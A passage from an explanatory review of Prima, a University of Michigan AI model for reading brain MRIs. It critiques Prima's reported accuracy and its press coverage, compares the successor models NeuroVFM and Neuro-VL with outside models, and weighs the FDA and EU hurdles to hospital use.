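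These sensitivities and specificities are assumptions. Prima's AUROC for Dandy-Walker malformation was 98.5% from the images alone, one of its best results. If the bell-curve approximation holds, a cut-off that caught 90% of cases would also wrongly flag about 3.7% of patients without it. That would mean roughly 1,090 false alarms and 40 correct ones a year, so about one flagged patient in 28 would have the malformation.

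The score can still be useful. A radiologist who opens the scan can usually confirm or reject a malformation of this size quickly, and a patient with a 1-in-28 chance is over 20 times as likely to have it as the average patient. But false alarms add up across the 52 conditions. If a hospital set every cut-off to wrongly flag 10% of the patients without that condition, a patient with none of the 52 would get about five false diagnoses on average. To avoid this, the hospital would need much stricter cut-offs for most conditions, which would miss more cases.

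### How the figure spread

News outlets repeated the 97.5% figure within days. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New AI-Powered Model Shows Promise in Reading and Diagnosing from Brain MRIs* (2026) put it directly under the headline on 9 February and kept the words "up to". The Business Standard's *Scientists develop AI model that can read MRI scans in seconds* also kept "up to" but attached the figure to the 30,000 scans of the one-year test, which is wrong if the figure came from BraTS.

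Other outlets dropped "up to" from their headlines. The investor site Securities.io ran *AI MRI Model Achieves 97.5% Diagnostic Accuracy*, and its summary applied the figure to 50 neurological conditions, presenting a best case as an overall result. MedBound Times included "up to" in the text of *Prima AI Model Interprets Brain MRI Scans in Seconds with 97.5% Accuracy*, but described that level of accuracy as "consistent with rigorous clinical evaluation metrics". The paper contains no comparison with radiologists that would support this description.

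Human Progress' *AI reads brain MRIs in seconds and flags emergencies* quotes a sentence from the news site ScienceDaily that describes Prima's accuracy as "reaching 97.5%". The sentence also appears in *AI Revolutionizes Brain MRI Diagnosis*, a notice the University of Michigan posted on 23 April on a site for its brain cancer researchers.

ScienceBlog reported the figures accurately. It gave the mean AUROC as 92.0% with clinical context and 90.1% from the images alone, and the number of studies as 29,431.

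### Video, ChatGPT and "every MRI"

Fromson defines a vision-language model as a system that can "simultaneously process video, images and text in real time". That describes some of these models but not Prima, which takes in stacks of still images and short texts. The slices in a stack show different places in the brain rather than different moments, though a radiologist may scroll through them like a film. Murphy's *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds*, written for the trade site Radiology Business, went further and called Prima a "video language model".

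Hollon's phrase "ChatGPT for medical imaging" also changed meaning. In the announcement, it refers to breadth. Most medical AI does one narrow task, while Prima's approach might one day extend to mammograms, chest X-rays and ultrasound. Murphy uses it to praise what the tool could do in rural hospitals without a specialist on hand. The paper partly supports the first meaning, since the same embeddings were used for diagnosis, urgency, referral and age. But all of Prima's training scans were MRIs, mostly of the head, so its use on other kinds of images is still only a plan. Hollon's other comparison, a "co-pilot" for interpreting scans, is closer to what the team built because it leaves the radiologist in charge.

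Fromson also writes that the team trained Prima on every MRI taken since the health system's radiology went digital, but the search covered only the head and neck, and the filters removed about a fifth of the results.

In the announcement, Samir Harake, a co-first author, says that Prima combines images with patients' medical history to reach "a comprehensive understanding of their health", but the history was a brief extract that only the diagnostic classifier used. Fromson also lists more detailed patient information as future work and describes the research as at an initial stage, a caution that much of the coverage left out.

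### Comment from outside the team

Most of the early praise came from people involved in the project. Murphy quotes only Hollon and Harake. In the announcement, Vikas Gulani, a co-author who chairs Michigan's radiology department, called Prima a "cutting-edge solution" with "tremendous, scalable potential."

Independent comment has been scarce. The most useful is the Neurocritical Care Society's *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* (2026), published on 20 May for specialists who treat patients with life-threatening brain conditions. These doctors already use AI products such as Viz.ai and RAPID to look for bleeds or blocked arteries on CT scans. The article describes Prima as a welcome move beyond such narrow tasks, because reading an MRI requires weighing several sequences together. It suggests that automatic flags could help at night or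 in hospitals with few radiologists.

According to the article, Prima can interpret a finding on the diffusion images alongside the FLAIR images, much as clinicians do. That is mostly fair, although Prima can't compare the same spot on both sets of images.

The Neurocritical Care Society also cautions that scanners and protocols differ between hospitals and that image quality varies. The scanner's maker had little effect in the Michigan test, but those scanners all served one health system. The Society also warns that Prima may perform less well on rare diseases. Its AUROCs didn't simply fall with rarity, since Dandy-Walker malformation was very rare but had one of the highest AUROCs. The warning applies better to alarms, because most alarms for a disease that rare would be false.

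The article gives the correct mean AUROC of 92.0%, then adds that accuracy "reached up to 97.5%". Its only listed reference is the journal paper, so a doctor could easily assume both numbers come from the same test.

Its most important objection for intensive care is that Prima analyses one study at a time. Patients there often have repeated scans, and doctors may urgently need to know whether a bleed or swelling has grown since the day before, which a high score on both days would not show.

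## Successor models and rival systems, 2025 to November 2026

Hollon's lab posted a preprint about its next model, NeuroVFM, before the Prima paper appeared in February 2026. NeuroVFM learns from CT scans as well as MRI. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper, *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026), in July. In November the lab released Neuro-VL, which answers questions about scans in words and can compare a new scan with an old one. Largely the same researchers built both models from the same hospital archive they used for Prima.

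### How NeuroVFM learns without reports

Prima learned by matching scans to reports, so it could not use studies without a report, and its training provided little signal about findings that radiologists left out. NeuroVFM's main training needs only images. The team hides most of a scan and trains a network to predict the hidden part from the visible part.

The team first cuts each volume into cubes about 1.6 centimetres across and discards the background. It then hides about 85% of the cubes, according to the preprint by Kondepudi and colleagues. Half the time, the visible cubes are near the surface, in places such as the face and scalp, and the network predicts deep structures such as the brainstem. The rest of the time, it predicts the outer parts from deep cubes.

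The network predicts the embeddings of the hidden cubes, not their brightness. One encoder, called the student, turns the visible cubes into embeddings. A second encoder, the teacher, takes in the whole volume and produces embeddings of the hidden cubes. A third network, the predictor, takes the student's output and the positions of the hidden cubes, and estimates what the teacher produced. Training minimises

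loss = distance between P(S(visible cubes), hidden positions) and T(hidden cubes)

where S is the student, T the teacher and P the predictor. Small errors count by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few very bad predictions don't dominate.

Training adjusts only the student and the predictor directly. If it also adjusted the teacher to reduce the loss, the networks could get a perfect score by giving every cube the same embedding, which would be useless. Instead, the teacher slowly follows the student. After each step, its parameters become

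new T = m × old T + (1 − m) × S

with m slightly below 1.

Predicting embeddings lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the random grain of an image. The team also trained a matching network to predict brightness instead, and its mean AUROC on diagnosis was 1.55 points lower. A possible drawback of predicting embeddings is that it may do little to teach the network to represent a small, isolated metastasis, because the surrounding brain contains no sign of it.

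The full collection contains 566,915 studies (275,981 MRI and 290,934 CT). It has more MRI studies than UM220K but fewer MRI sequences (3.65 million compared with 5.6 million), perhaps because the team removed more of the images that scanners compute from other images.

Kondepudi and colleagues write that they trained NeuroVFM on 5.24 million volumes, but the true number may be a little lower. In the journal version's methods section, 5.24 million is the size of the whole collection, including the test year, which supplied at least 50,293 of the studies, or 9%. In the preprint, the total is the same but the cut-off date is before the test year.

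Training took fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what Prima needed.

### A direct comparison with Prima

The team tested NeuroVFM on scans from June 2023 to May 2024, the same period as Prima's test. Using images alone, it had a mean AUROC of 92.5% across 74 MRI diagnoses and 92.7% across 82 CT diagnoses. Prima's 92.0% is not directly comparable, because Prima also used the clinical history and was tested on a different list of diagnoses.

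Unlike the preprint, the journal version includes a fairer comparison. The team froze each model and trained the same type of classifier on its embeddings, using the same labels.

| Model | What it learned from | NeuroVFM's lead in mean AUROC | Scans compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLIP | Michigan scans and reports | 0.98 points | MRI and CT |
| NeuroMAE | Michigan scans, by predicting brightness | 1.55 points | MRI and CT |
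| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion ordinary pictures | 2.24 points | MRI and CT |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million medical pictures and captions | 2.88 points | MRI and CT |
| Prima | Michigan MRI scans and reports | 3.87 points | MRI only |

Prima's mean AUROC in this test was therefore about 88.6%. It misranked about 11 in every 100 pairs of patients, compared with seven to eight for NeuroVFM.

Prima also trailed by more than BiomedCLIP did, even though BiomedCLIP had never trained on a Michigan scan. In the Prima paper, Prima had beaten BiomedCLIP by about 2 points. The order may not really have reversed, because BiomedCLIP's figure in the table includes CT. But BiomedCLIP probably benefited from the new classifier, which learns which parts of a study to weight most heavily instead of averaging every slice equally. Prima has less to gain from this because it has already condensed each sequence.

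The 88.6% measures how useful Prima's embeddings are for building a new classifier. It doesn't replace the earlier 90.1%, because this test didn't use the classifier that Hollon's team published with Prima.

Prima's late merging of sequences is a more likely cause of its weaker results than its training on reports. The lab's earlier retest had also suggested late merging as a cause. Training on reports doesn't seem to have limited Prima, since HLIP also learned from reports and nearly matched NeuroVFM on MRI. NeuroVFM was significantly better in five of 18 groups of MRI diagnoses and HLIP in one, with no clear difference in the other 12.

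The same experiments help answer the open question of whether returning patients inflated the results of Prima's one-year test. Kondepudi and colleagues found that 34.7% of the patients in their MRI test also had scans in the training data. When they repeated all the evaluations without those patients' studies, neither the overall results nor the ranking of the models changed much. Prima's test covered the same year at the same hospitals, so the overlap was probably similar and its effect probably small.

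NeuroVFM did much better than HLIP at detecting Alzheimer's disease, which radiology reports hardly cover. The team trained Alzheimer's classifiers on ADNI and tested them on two other public collections. NeuroVFM's AUROC was 93.5% on the Australian collection AIBL and 88.1% on OASIS-1, compared with 76.2% and 69.1% for HLIP. These tests compared people with clear dementia to people without symptoms. They left out very mild cases, which are the hardest to recognise and the ones where a doctor would most want help.

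### Written findings and one week of triage

To let NeuroVFM generate text, the team connected it to Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. A small network condensed each sequence to 64 embeddings that the language model could process like words. The team trained the combined model on lists of findings that GPT-4.1-mini had extracted from radiology reports, and showed it studies with rare conditions more often.

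Researchers compared NeuroVFM's output with that of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 Michigan imaging studies, half MRI and half CT, with equal numbers of unremarkable, routine and urgent cases. Each model wrote its findings, and a general language model then assigned an urgency level from the text alone. The assigned level was correct more often with NeuroVFM's findings, by 11.0 percentage points over GPT-5's and 20.3 points over Claude's.

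About 10% of NeuroVFM's reports had errors in the key findings, compared with 20% of GPT-5's. Three clinicians who didn't know which model had written which report preferred NeuroVFM's by more than two to one. All three were co-authors, and Hollon alone did the detailed count of errors, so an outside panel would have been more convincing.

The general models also got less of each study because of limits on input size. GPT-5 received at most 15 sequences per study and Claude four, with every second slice left out. However, the team found that going from five to 15 sequences improved accuracy only slightly, so the smaller input probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

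The next test followed patients as they arrived, which Prima's tests never did. From 18 to 25 January 2026, the team ran NeuroVFM on every MRI and CT study of the head and neck at Michigan Medicine. The test was silent, meaning the results did not affect anyone's care. GPT-5 screened NeuroVFM's written findings for a list of critical conditions. Clinicians then read the flagged findings and the reason for each scan, and decided which patients were urgent.

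| Outcome | Urgent patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and clinicians judged it urgent | 134 | 13 |
| Flagged, but clinicians judged it not urgent | 0 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 947 |

The figures in the table add up to 1,155, the total given in the paper, but the paper's separate counts of 601 MRIs and 544 CTs add up to 1,145.

The process raised few false alarms. Clinicians had to look at only 187 sets of findings, and 134 of the 147 patients they judged urgent were urgent. But the process missed 21 of the 155 urgent patients, a sensitivity of 86.5%. In all 21 cases NeuroVFM had not mentioned the critical finding, so nothing prompted a clinician to look. When GPT-5 wrote the findings, the process missed almost four times as many, about half of the urgent patients.

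The team reports a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, the average of the 86.5% sensitivity and a specificity of 98.7%. That figure is for NeuroVFM, GPT-5 and the clinicians working in sequence. It includes a small correction that a hospital wouldn't get, because the team checked all the unflagged findings and moved one study that GPT-5 should have flagged to the flagged group.

Missing one urgent patient in seven may be acceptable for a worklist if those patients stay where they were in the queue, but it would be dangerous if doctors took the lack of a flag to mean that a scan could wait. The figures also combine MRI with CT, which doctors use more often in emergencies, so they don't show how NeuroVFM would perform on Michigan's slow MRI queue.

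### How Neuro-VL turns a scan into an answer

NeuroVFM lists findings but, unlike Neuro-VL, can't answer questions about them. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* describes Neuro-VL's training data as 961,683 MRI and CT studies from 440,236 patients, all from Michigan Medicine's archive, with 50,177 held back for validation and testing.

This time the team split the data so that no returning patient could appear in both the training data and the test pool. Studies from 1 July 2025 onwards went into the test pool, along with any older scans from the same patients. This removed 25,817 studies from the training data.

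The first of Neuro-VL's three parts is a visual encoder with 24 layers, arranged in four groups of six. In each group, four layers compare blocks within neighbouring slices, one compares blocks across a whole scan, and the last compares blocks across the whole study. This last layer lets blocks from a FLAIR image and a contrast image interact directly, which they never do in Prima.

The encoder learned from summaries of radiology reports, as Prima did, but with two matching tasks at once:

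L = ½ L(one sentence) + ½ L(whole summary)

Each half is a contrastive loss like Prima's. The first trains the encoder to match a scan to one sentence picked at random from its summary, so the encoder can learn from the one line about a small aneurysm separately from the rest of a long summary.

The second part, a connector, merges each group of four neighbouring blocks and converts the result to 4,096 numbers, the format in which the language model represents words. A full-size scan becomes 392 of these "words". The third part is the language model itself, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It takes in the scans and the user's question and writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. Training minimises

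loss = −Σ log p(next word | scans, question, words so far)

so the model gets a lower loss when it gives a high probability to each word of the reference answer.

GPT-5 models produced the reference answers by turning the radiologists' reports into about 740,000 questions and answers. Specialists then tested each version of Neuro-VL and reported its faults. Early versions gave different answers when someone reworded a question. They also described findings on diffusion images that the study didn't include. The team therefore trained Neuro-VL to list the available scans first, then describe what is visible on each, and only then answer.

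A written report can give alternative explanations for a finding, which Prima's 52 scores cannot express. In one published example, a patient had a 1.5-centimetre lesion beside an old surgical cavity, and Neuro-VL reported that it could be a tumour growing back or an effect of treatment.

Neuro-VL also learned to compare two studies of the same patient, using a further 230,000 examples. For one patient with blood collections on both sides of the brain, it reported that the left one had grown to 2.1 centimetres over six months while the right one had shrunk. Prima would have produced only two separate scores for subdural haematoma.

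On 734 pairs of Michigan studies, Neuro-VL correctly answered 87.5% of questions about what had changed, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. On whether the disease was getting better or worse, Neuro-VL scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 86.5%. On public scans of gliomas and meningiomas, Neuro-VL's estimates of a tumour's size in each direction were off by 7 to 9 millimetres on average, so a doctor couldn't rely on them to detect a few millimetres of growth.

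Neuro-VL also takes in fewer scans than Prima. During training it received at most eight scans from one study, or 16 when comparing two studies, while Prima accepts all the scans in an average Michigan study, about 25. Studies in the main benchmark averaged between four and five scans.

### The benchmark of 31,975 questions

The team built its own benchmark from Michigan's held-back studies and 24 public datasets, with scans from 21 countries. The benchmark has 31,975 questions with fixed answers about where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what disease it is. The team sorted the questions into 17 combinations of task and data source and averaged the results.

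Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points, Google's open model Gemma 4 by 16.9, and NeuroVFM by 23.0. The next table gives the share of correct answers on six-option diagnosis questions, where guessing would score about 17%. CTRG is a public collection of CT scans with reports.

| Data | GPT-5.4 | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan MRI | 58% | 58% | 81% |
| Michigan CT | 61% | 56% | 85% |
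| CTRG | 64% | 61% | 85% |

Neuro-VL did as well on the outside CT scans as on Michigan's. This result is more encouraging than those from Prima's outside tests, because the outside CT collection includes normal scans and many kinds of disease.

Neuro-VL did not lead on every test. On a public set of gliomas, GPT-5.4 chose the right location for 99% of the tumours and Neuro-VL for 85%. On 500 scans of meningiomas, Gemma 4 named the disease correctly for 81% and Neuro-VL for 64%. The 20 public brain MRI collections were also easier than ordinary practice in one respect, because where experts had outlined the lesions, the team used only those larger than the median.

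The 23-point lead over NeuroVFM partly results from the test method. NeuroVFM can't take questions, so GPT-5.4 answered them using only NeuroVFM's written findings. If a question was about a tumour's texture and the findings mentioned only the tumour, GPT-5.4 had to guess, even though NeuroVFM's embeddings might have contained the answer.

GPT-5 models wrote the test questions for the four sources that had radiology reports, two from Michigan and two public. They also wrote Neuro-VL's training questions, using the same kind of Michigan report. Neuro-VL was therefore trained on hundreds of thousands of similar questions, while GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 were not. This could explain some of Neuro-VL's lead, particularly on Michigan's own studies. The similarity matters less for the other 22 public datasets, where the answers came from expert annotations and disease labels.

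To evaluate written reports, the team used another language model as a judge. It compared two reports with the radiologist's original and chose the one that covered more of the important findings and invented fewer. When the two reports came from Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4, it chose Neuro-VL's 2.4 times as often. The team had checked the judge against three experts on 200 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.55, compared with 0.64 among the experts.

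That is good enough to trust a lead of this size, but the check used reports by GPT-5 and NeuroVFM, so it couldn't show whether the judge favours Neuro-VL's style. Such a bias is possible because Neuro-VL learned from Michigan's reports, and for Michigan's studies the judge compared its text with other Michigan reports.

GPT-5.4 was the only proprietary general model in the benchmark. The version tested dates from 5 March 2026, eight months before the Neuro-VL paper, and stronger general models came out in between. The results are good evidence that specialised training on hospital scans beat a leading general model of early 2026, but not that it beats the newer ones.

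### Prompts that assume the wrong diagnosis

Doctors usually order a scan because they suspect a particular condition, and they may be wrong. The team therefore tested whether a false assumption in the question would change a model's interpretation of the scan. For example, it gave the models a scan of a glioma (a brain tumor) and asked about the features of "the patient's infarct" (a stroke). A model passed if its answer still fit the real disease.

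| Scans | Question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 normal studies | Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| | Assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| | Assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| 246 gliomas and strokes | Gives the correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| | Gives the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| | Gives the correct location | 100% | 100% |
| | Gives the wrong location | 91.5% | 57.7% |

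When a question included the correct diagnosis, a model could score 100% by repeating it, so GPT-5.4's 99.6% on those questions doesn't establish that it is better than Neuro-VL, which scored 95.1%. The 44.5% shows that GPT-5.4 often did something close to repeating the diagnosis it was given. This is more worrying because its standard instructions for the benchmark had told it to check whether the images supported what a question assumed.

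Neuro-VL had an advantage on this test because the team had trained it to correct false assumptions in questions. They did this by pairing questions written for one patient's scan with a different patient's scan. The test therefore shows that such training works, but not that specialised models are naturally harder to mislead. GPT-5.4 might improve as much with the same training.

The assumptions were also unusually blunt. In a test closer to how doctors request scans, the team put the misleading information in a short clinical history and then asked a neutral question. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 70% to 86% of the gliomas and strokes, depending on the type of history, and Neuro-VL on 87% to 96%, a much smaller gap than with the blunt assumptions.

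The team also claims in the abstract that Neuro-VL resisted misleading assumptions better than leading models from Google. The methods section describes this test only for Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4.

### Other groups' models on unfamiliar scans

Research from outside Michigan gives a better idea of how such models perform on unfamiliar scans. BrainIAC, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, was trained on about 32,000 brain MRI scans using contrastive learning, without reports. In *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept its weights fixed and trained small classifiers on its embeddings. Its AUROC was 0.725 for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing and 0.532 for Parkinson's disease, barely better than chance. DINOv3, which was trained only on ordinary images, scored higher on both.

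Wu and colleagues were presenting a competing model, and freezing BrainIAC put it at a disadvantage because its developers relied on fine-tuning the whole network for each task. Even so, training a model on brain scans does not guarantee that its embeddings will work well for every brain disease.

NeuroVFM has had a more demanding outside test. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with BrainIAC and the paper's own model, Neuro-JEPA, on scans from New York University, Massachusetts General Hospital and 12 public datasets. Neuro-JEPA did best overall, although its training set had fewer than a third as many scans as NeuroVFM's.

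The NYU comparison favours Neuro-JEPA, since its developers work there and trained it on a large health system's archive. The comparison at Massachusetts General is fairer, and Neuro-JEPA's lead over NeuroVFM was smaller there. Huang and colleagues also kept NeuroVFM frozen but fully fine-tuned the other models. Their main comparison used one MRI sequence at a time, whereas NeuroVFM's developers give its classifier the whole study.

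On the public datasets, Neuro-JEPA was the only foundation model that did better on average than an ordinary convolutional network trained from scratch for each task. NeuroVFM and BrainIAC did not, despite their earlier training.

The organisers of FOMO25, one of the two 2025 contests that Gordaliza's team entered, reached a more favourable conclusion about pretraining. Their report, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 models from 16 teams. The teams adapted their models to three tasks using very few examples from India and the United States, and the organisers tested the models on scans from Danish hospitals.

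| Task | Examples for adapting the model | Danish test scans | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a stroke | 21 | 320 | AUROC 0.789 |
| Outline a meningioma | 23 | 107 | Overlap score 0.275 out of 1 |
| Estimate age | 200 | 800 | Average error 6.8 years |

Sixteen of the 19 models ranked above a baseline trained only on the same few examples. In stroke detection, the best model also scored about 10 AUROC points higher than a baseline trained on Danish scans. Pretraining helped the models perform better on scans from a new country.

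But the results were still far too poor to use on patients. The best stroke detector put about one in five pairs in the wrong order, and an overlap of 0.275 means most outlines were badly off. A hospital that wanted to adapt such a model would need many more than 21 local examples. Larger models and longer training did not reliably improve the results.

Scans can also be unfamiliar because something went wrong in the scanner. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, took MRI scans of 95 glioma patients from six centres in Nigeria and added seven kinds of artificial fault, such as blur, noise and ghost copies of the head. They then measured how much each model's embeddings changed, using

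CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X holds the embeddings of the clean scans and Y those of the damaged ones, each with its average subtracted. A value of 1 means that the patients keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and a value near 0 means that the arrangement is lost.

BrainIAC was the most sensitive of the five models to image faults, with values near 0 for some of them. NeuroVFM remained stable under blur, changes in contrast and ghosting, but not when radio interference covered the image in stripes. The most stable model, 3DINO, had trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, a small fraction of NeuroVFM's data, so training on more brain scans evidently isn't enough to protect a model from every fault.

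Because the measure subtracts the averages, it stays at 1 if a fault shifts every patient's embedding by the same amount. This matters in a hospital because such a shift could still push many scores across a fixed cut-off. Mielcarz and colleagues saw NeuroVFM's embeddings form separate groups for different faults, but they didn't test whether its diagnoses changed.

### Whether anyone outside Michigan has tested Prima

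None of these four groups tested Prima. Wu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Mielcarz and colleagues left it out of their comparisons, and it isn't on Munk and colleagues' leaderboard. Prima's developers and their lab ran the tests of the model on public scans.

Outside tests of NeuroVFM and BrainIAC show why Prima needs one too, though their results can't be applied to Prima because the models differ too much in design and training. NeuroVFM ranked first in its developers' main comparison, but a simple network outperformed it when another group chose the tasks. Prima's code and parameters are available, so other researchers could run a similar test.

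### Prima's limits in the newer models

The two successors removed several of Prima's limits, but neither removed all of them.

| Prima | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Reads MRI only | Also reads CT | Also reads CT |
| Writes no reports | Writes lists of findings with an added language model | Writes full reports and answers questions |
| Handles one study at a time | Same | Compares two studies |
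| Probably has some patients in both training and test data | Same, but with little effect on results | Keeps patients apart |
| Tested only on past scans | Also tested on one week of new scans | Tested only on past scans |
| Learned from one health system's archive | Same | Same |
| No comparison with radiologists reading the same scans | Same | Same |

The labels have improved somewhat. An expert checked the labels for five of Prima's 52 diagnoses. Two experts checked all 156 of NeuroVFM's, reading two reports that the language model had labelled positive and two it had labelled negative for each diagnosis. Four reports are enough to catch a label that is badly wrong, but far too few to measure its error rate. Like Meissner, the experts checked the labels against the reports rather than the images.

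Neuro-VL's public datasets avoid this problem where specialists annotated the images directly. But they cover fewer diseases, mainly tumours, strokes, bleeds and multiple sclerosis, so most of the rare conditions on Prima's list can still be tested only against radiology reports.

Using Neuro-VL in place of Prima to order a worklist would also require an extra step. Software needs a number for each study to sort the queue, and Prima supplies one directly. Neuro-VL produces text, which another program or a person would have to convert into a ranking. Its written reasoning makes an answer easier to check, but the team acknowledges that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

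## Prospects for hospital use as of December 2026

Every published test of Prima used scans from ordinary care or research collections, and none affected anyone's treatment. Before a hospital could rely on the model for new patients, someone would have to turn the research code into a product, get regulatory approval and find out whether using it benefits patients.

### Research code and an offer to companies

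Lyu and colleagues released Prima's code under the open-source MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell software for any purpose. They offer the model's parameters under an MIT licence too, but "for investigational use only", which conflicts with the licence's standard terms. They evidently mean that researchers may test Prima but hospitals shouldn't use it to treat patients.

The university also lists Prima among its available inventions. The entry, *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*, names Hollon as the inventor and doesn't name a licensee. Some of the marketing goes well beyond the paper. The university calls Prima "plug-and-play" for hospital computer systems, though the published tests ran on a research cluster. It says Prima explains its reasoning, but LIME only highlights blocks of a scan. It also claims that Prima reduces rural patients'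 longer waits, which nobody has tested. The entry's figure for global MRI demand, a doubling every six years, is doubtful because it matches the growth of Michigan's own archive.

### Exams first, then supervised practice

Lyu and colleagues write that their study covers only the first stage of a certification pathway that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed in *The Lancet* in January 2025. That stage uses standardised tests and scenarios to check basic competence. The pathway is modelled on the training of doctors, who take exams, then work under supervision, and then work independently, with periodic checks.

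In a separate, more detailed proposal, Eric Bressman and colleagues want regulators to license AI much as they license doctors and nurse practitioners, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. In an interview with Penn LDI, a researcher named Bergman gives the example of an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant board exams. It would then work under supervision in the clinic, like a doctor in residency.

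Prima hasn't finished the exam stage by that standard, because no radiologist took the one-year test and there is no human median to compare it with.

It is also unclear who would run such a scheme. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* mentions two candidates, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a new national board run jointly by government and the private sector.

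In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that explores a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two steps before a product reaches the market: benchmarking on reusable tests, then "clinical confirmation", which could mean running the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside normal care, or conducting a prospective study. The FDA might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

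*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not law, and the FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper concerns Neuro-VL, which writes text, more than Prima, which outputs a fixed set of numbers. In the paper's terms, Prima has had a retrospective evaluation on real patients. NeuroVFM went one step further in January 2026, when it ran silently for a week.

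The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would help models like these, which cover too many conditions to test each one exhaustively. But Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

### What the FDA requires today

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and imaging AI usually falls in the middle one, Class II. To get what is called 510(k) clearance, the developer normally has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no suitable product exists for comparison, the developer can ask the FDA to create a new category.

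The evidence depends on the product's intended use, so the same network could need quite different studies.

| Intended use | What the software may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alert clinicians to a scan or help prioritise it | Sensitivity and specificity on scans with known findings, and speed of the alert |
| Detection | Mark suspicious places on the images | The software's own performance, plus proof that doctors read better with it |
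| Detection and diagnosis | Mark a finding and characterise the disease | The software's own performance, plus proof that doctors read better with it |

Triage is the regulatory category that best suits Prima's urgency scores, and it requires the least evidence. Triage software may not point to a location in the image or remove scans from the queue, and ordinary reading must remain the default for every patient. A product that showed radiologists LIME's coloured blocks would therefore have to meet the rules for detection. One that showed a ranked list of likely diagnoses would probably fall under the rules for diagnosis.

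### Why 52 diagnoses are hard to clear

Many clearances cover a single finding. For example, Harrison.ai's software looks for recent strokes on brain CT scans. The company reports a sensitivity of 89.2% on thin slices and 85.7% on thick ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*.

Products that cover several findings have also reached the market. AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* reports that the FDA cleared a product from the start-up a2z Radiology AI that flags seven urgent conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. In early 2026 Aidoc, whose software for brain bleeds had mixed results in hospitals, won clearance for 11 more findings on abdominal CT, bringing the total in one workflow to 14. Aidoc built the product on a foundation model. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance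 for CT triage system*, the company reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 new findings.

So using a foundation model does not prevent FDA clearance. *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the successful approach as a "constrained shell, generalist core". The network inside may be general, but the company makes a few narrow claims and validates each one. Aidoc's Breakthrough Device status, which the FDA gives to promising products for serious conditions, also allowed parallel review of ten or more findings in a single submission, according to Radiology Business' *FDA grants Breakthrough Device status to artificial intelligence triage solution from Aidoc*.

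Measuring Prima's sensitivity for each of its 52 diagnoses would take many patients. If the true sensitivity for a condition is 90%, a test on 50 people who have it typically gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Even that fairly loose estimate would require up to 2,600 confirmed cases across all 52 diagnoses. Collecting 50 cases of Dandy-Walker malformation would take more than a year of Michigan's scans. The developer would also need specialists to establish the correct diagnoses, because GPT-4's reading of old reports would be a weak basis for a safety claim.

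A company would more likely start with a few emergencies, such as bleeds and strokes, but these are among Prima's weaker groups. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, and with sensitivity set equal to specificity, Prima's AUROCs from the images alone correspond to about 79% on both measures for bleeds and 80% for strokes. Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's figures look much better, though the comparison is partly unfair to Prima because the figures come from different scans and Prima's test year included old and faint bleeds that a triage product could leave out of its claims. Still, a developer would probably have to retrain Prima's classifier for these emergencies or start from one of the lab's newer models.

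The European Union regulates triage software under the same rules as other software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Its Medical Device Regulation puts such software in at least Class IIa, and in Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A missed brain bleed could cause either, so Prima would probably fall into one of the higher classes. An independent body would have to review the evidence before Prima could carry the CE mark. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for medical AI that needs such a review.

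### Connecting the model to the queue

Hollon's team copied Michigan's scans from the archive in bulk. A live service would have to receive each study when the technologist finishes it, wait for all the sequences, run Prima and send the score to the worklist. None of this needs much computing, but the hospital would need software that the published research code doesn't provide, and a plan for days when the service fails, most obviously returning to the usual reading order.

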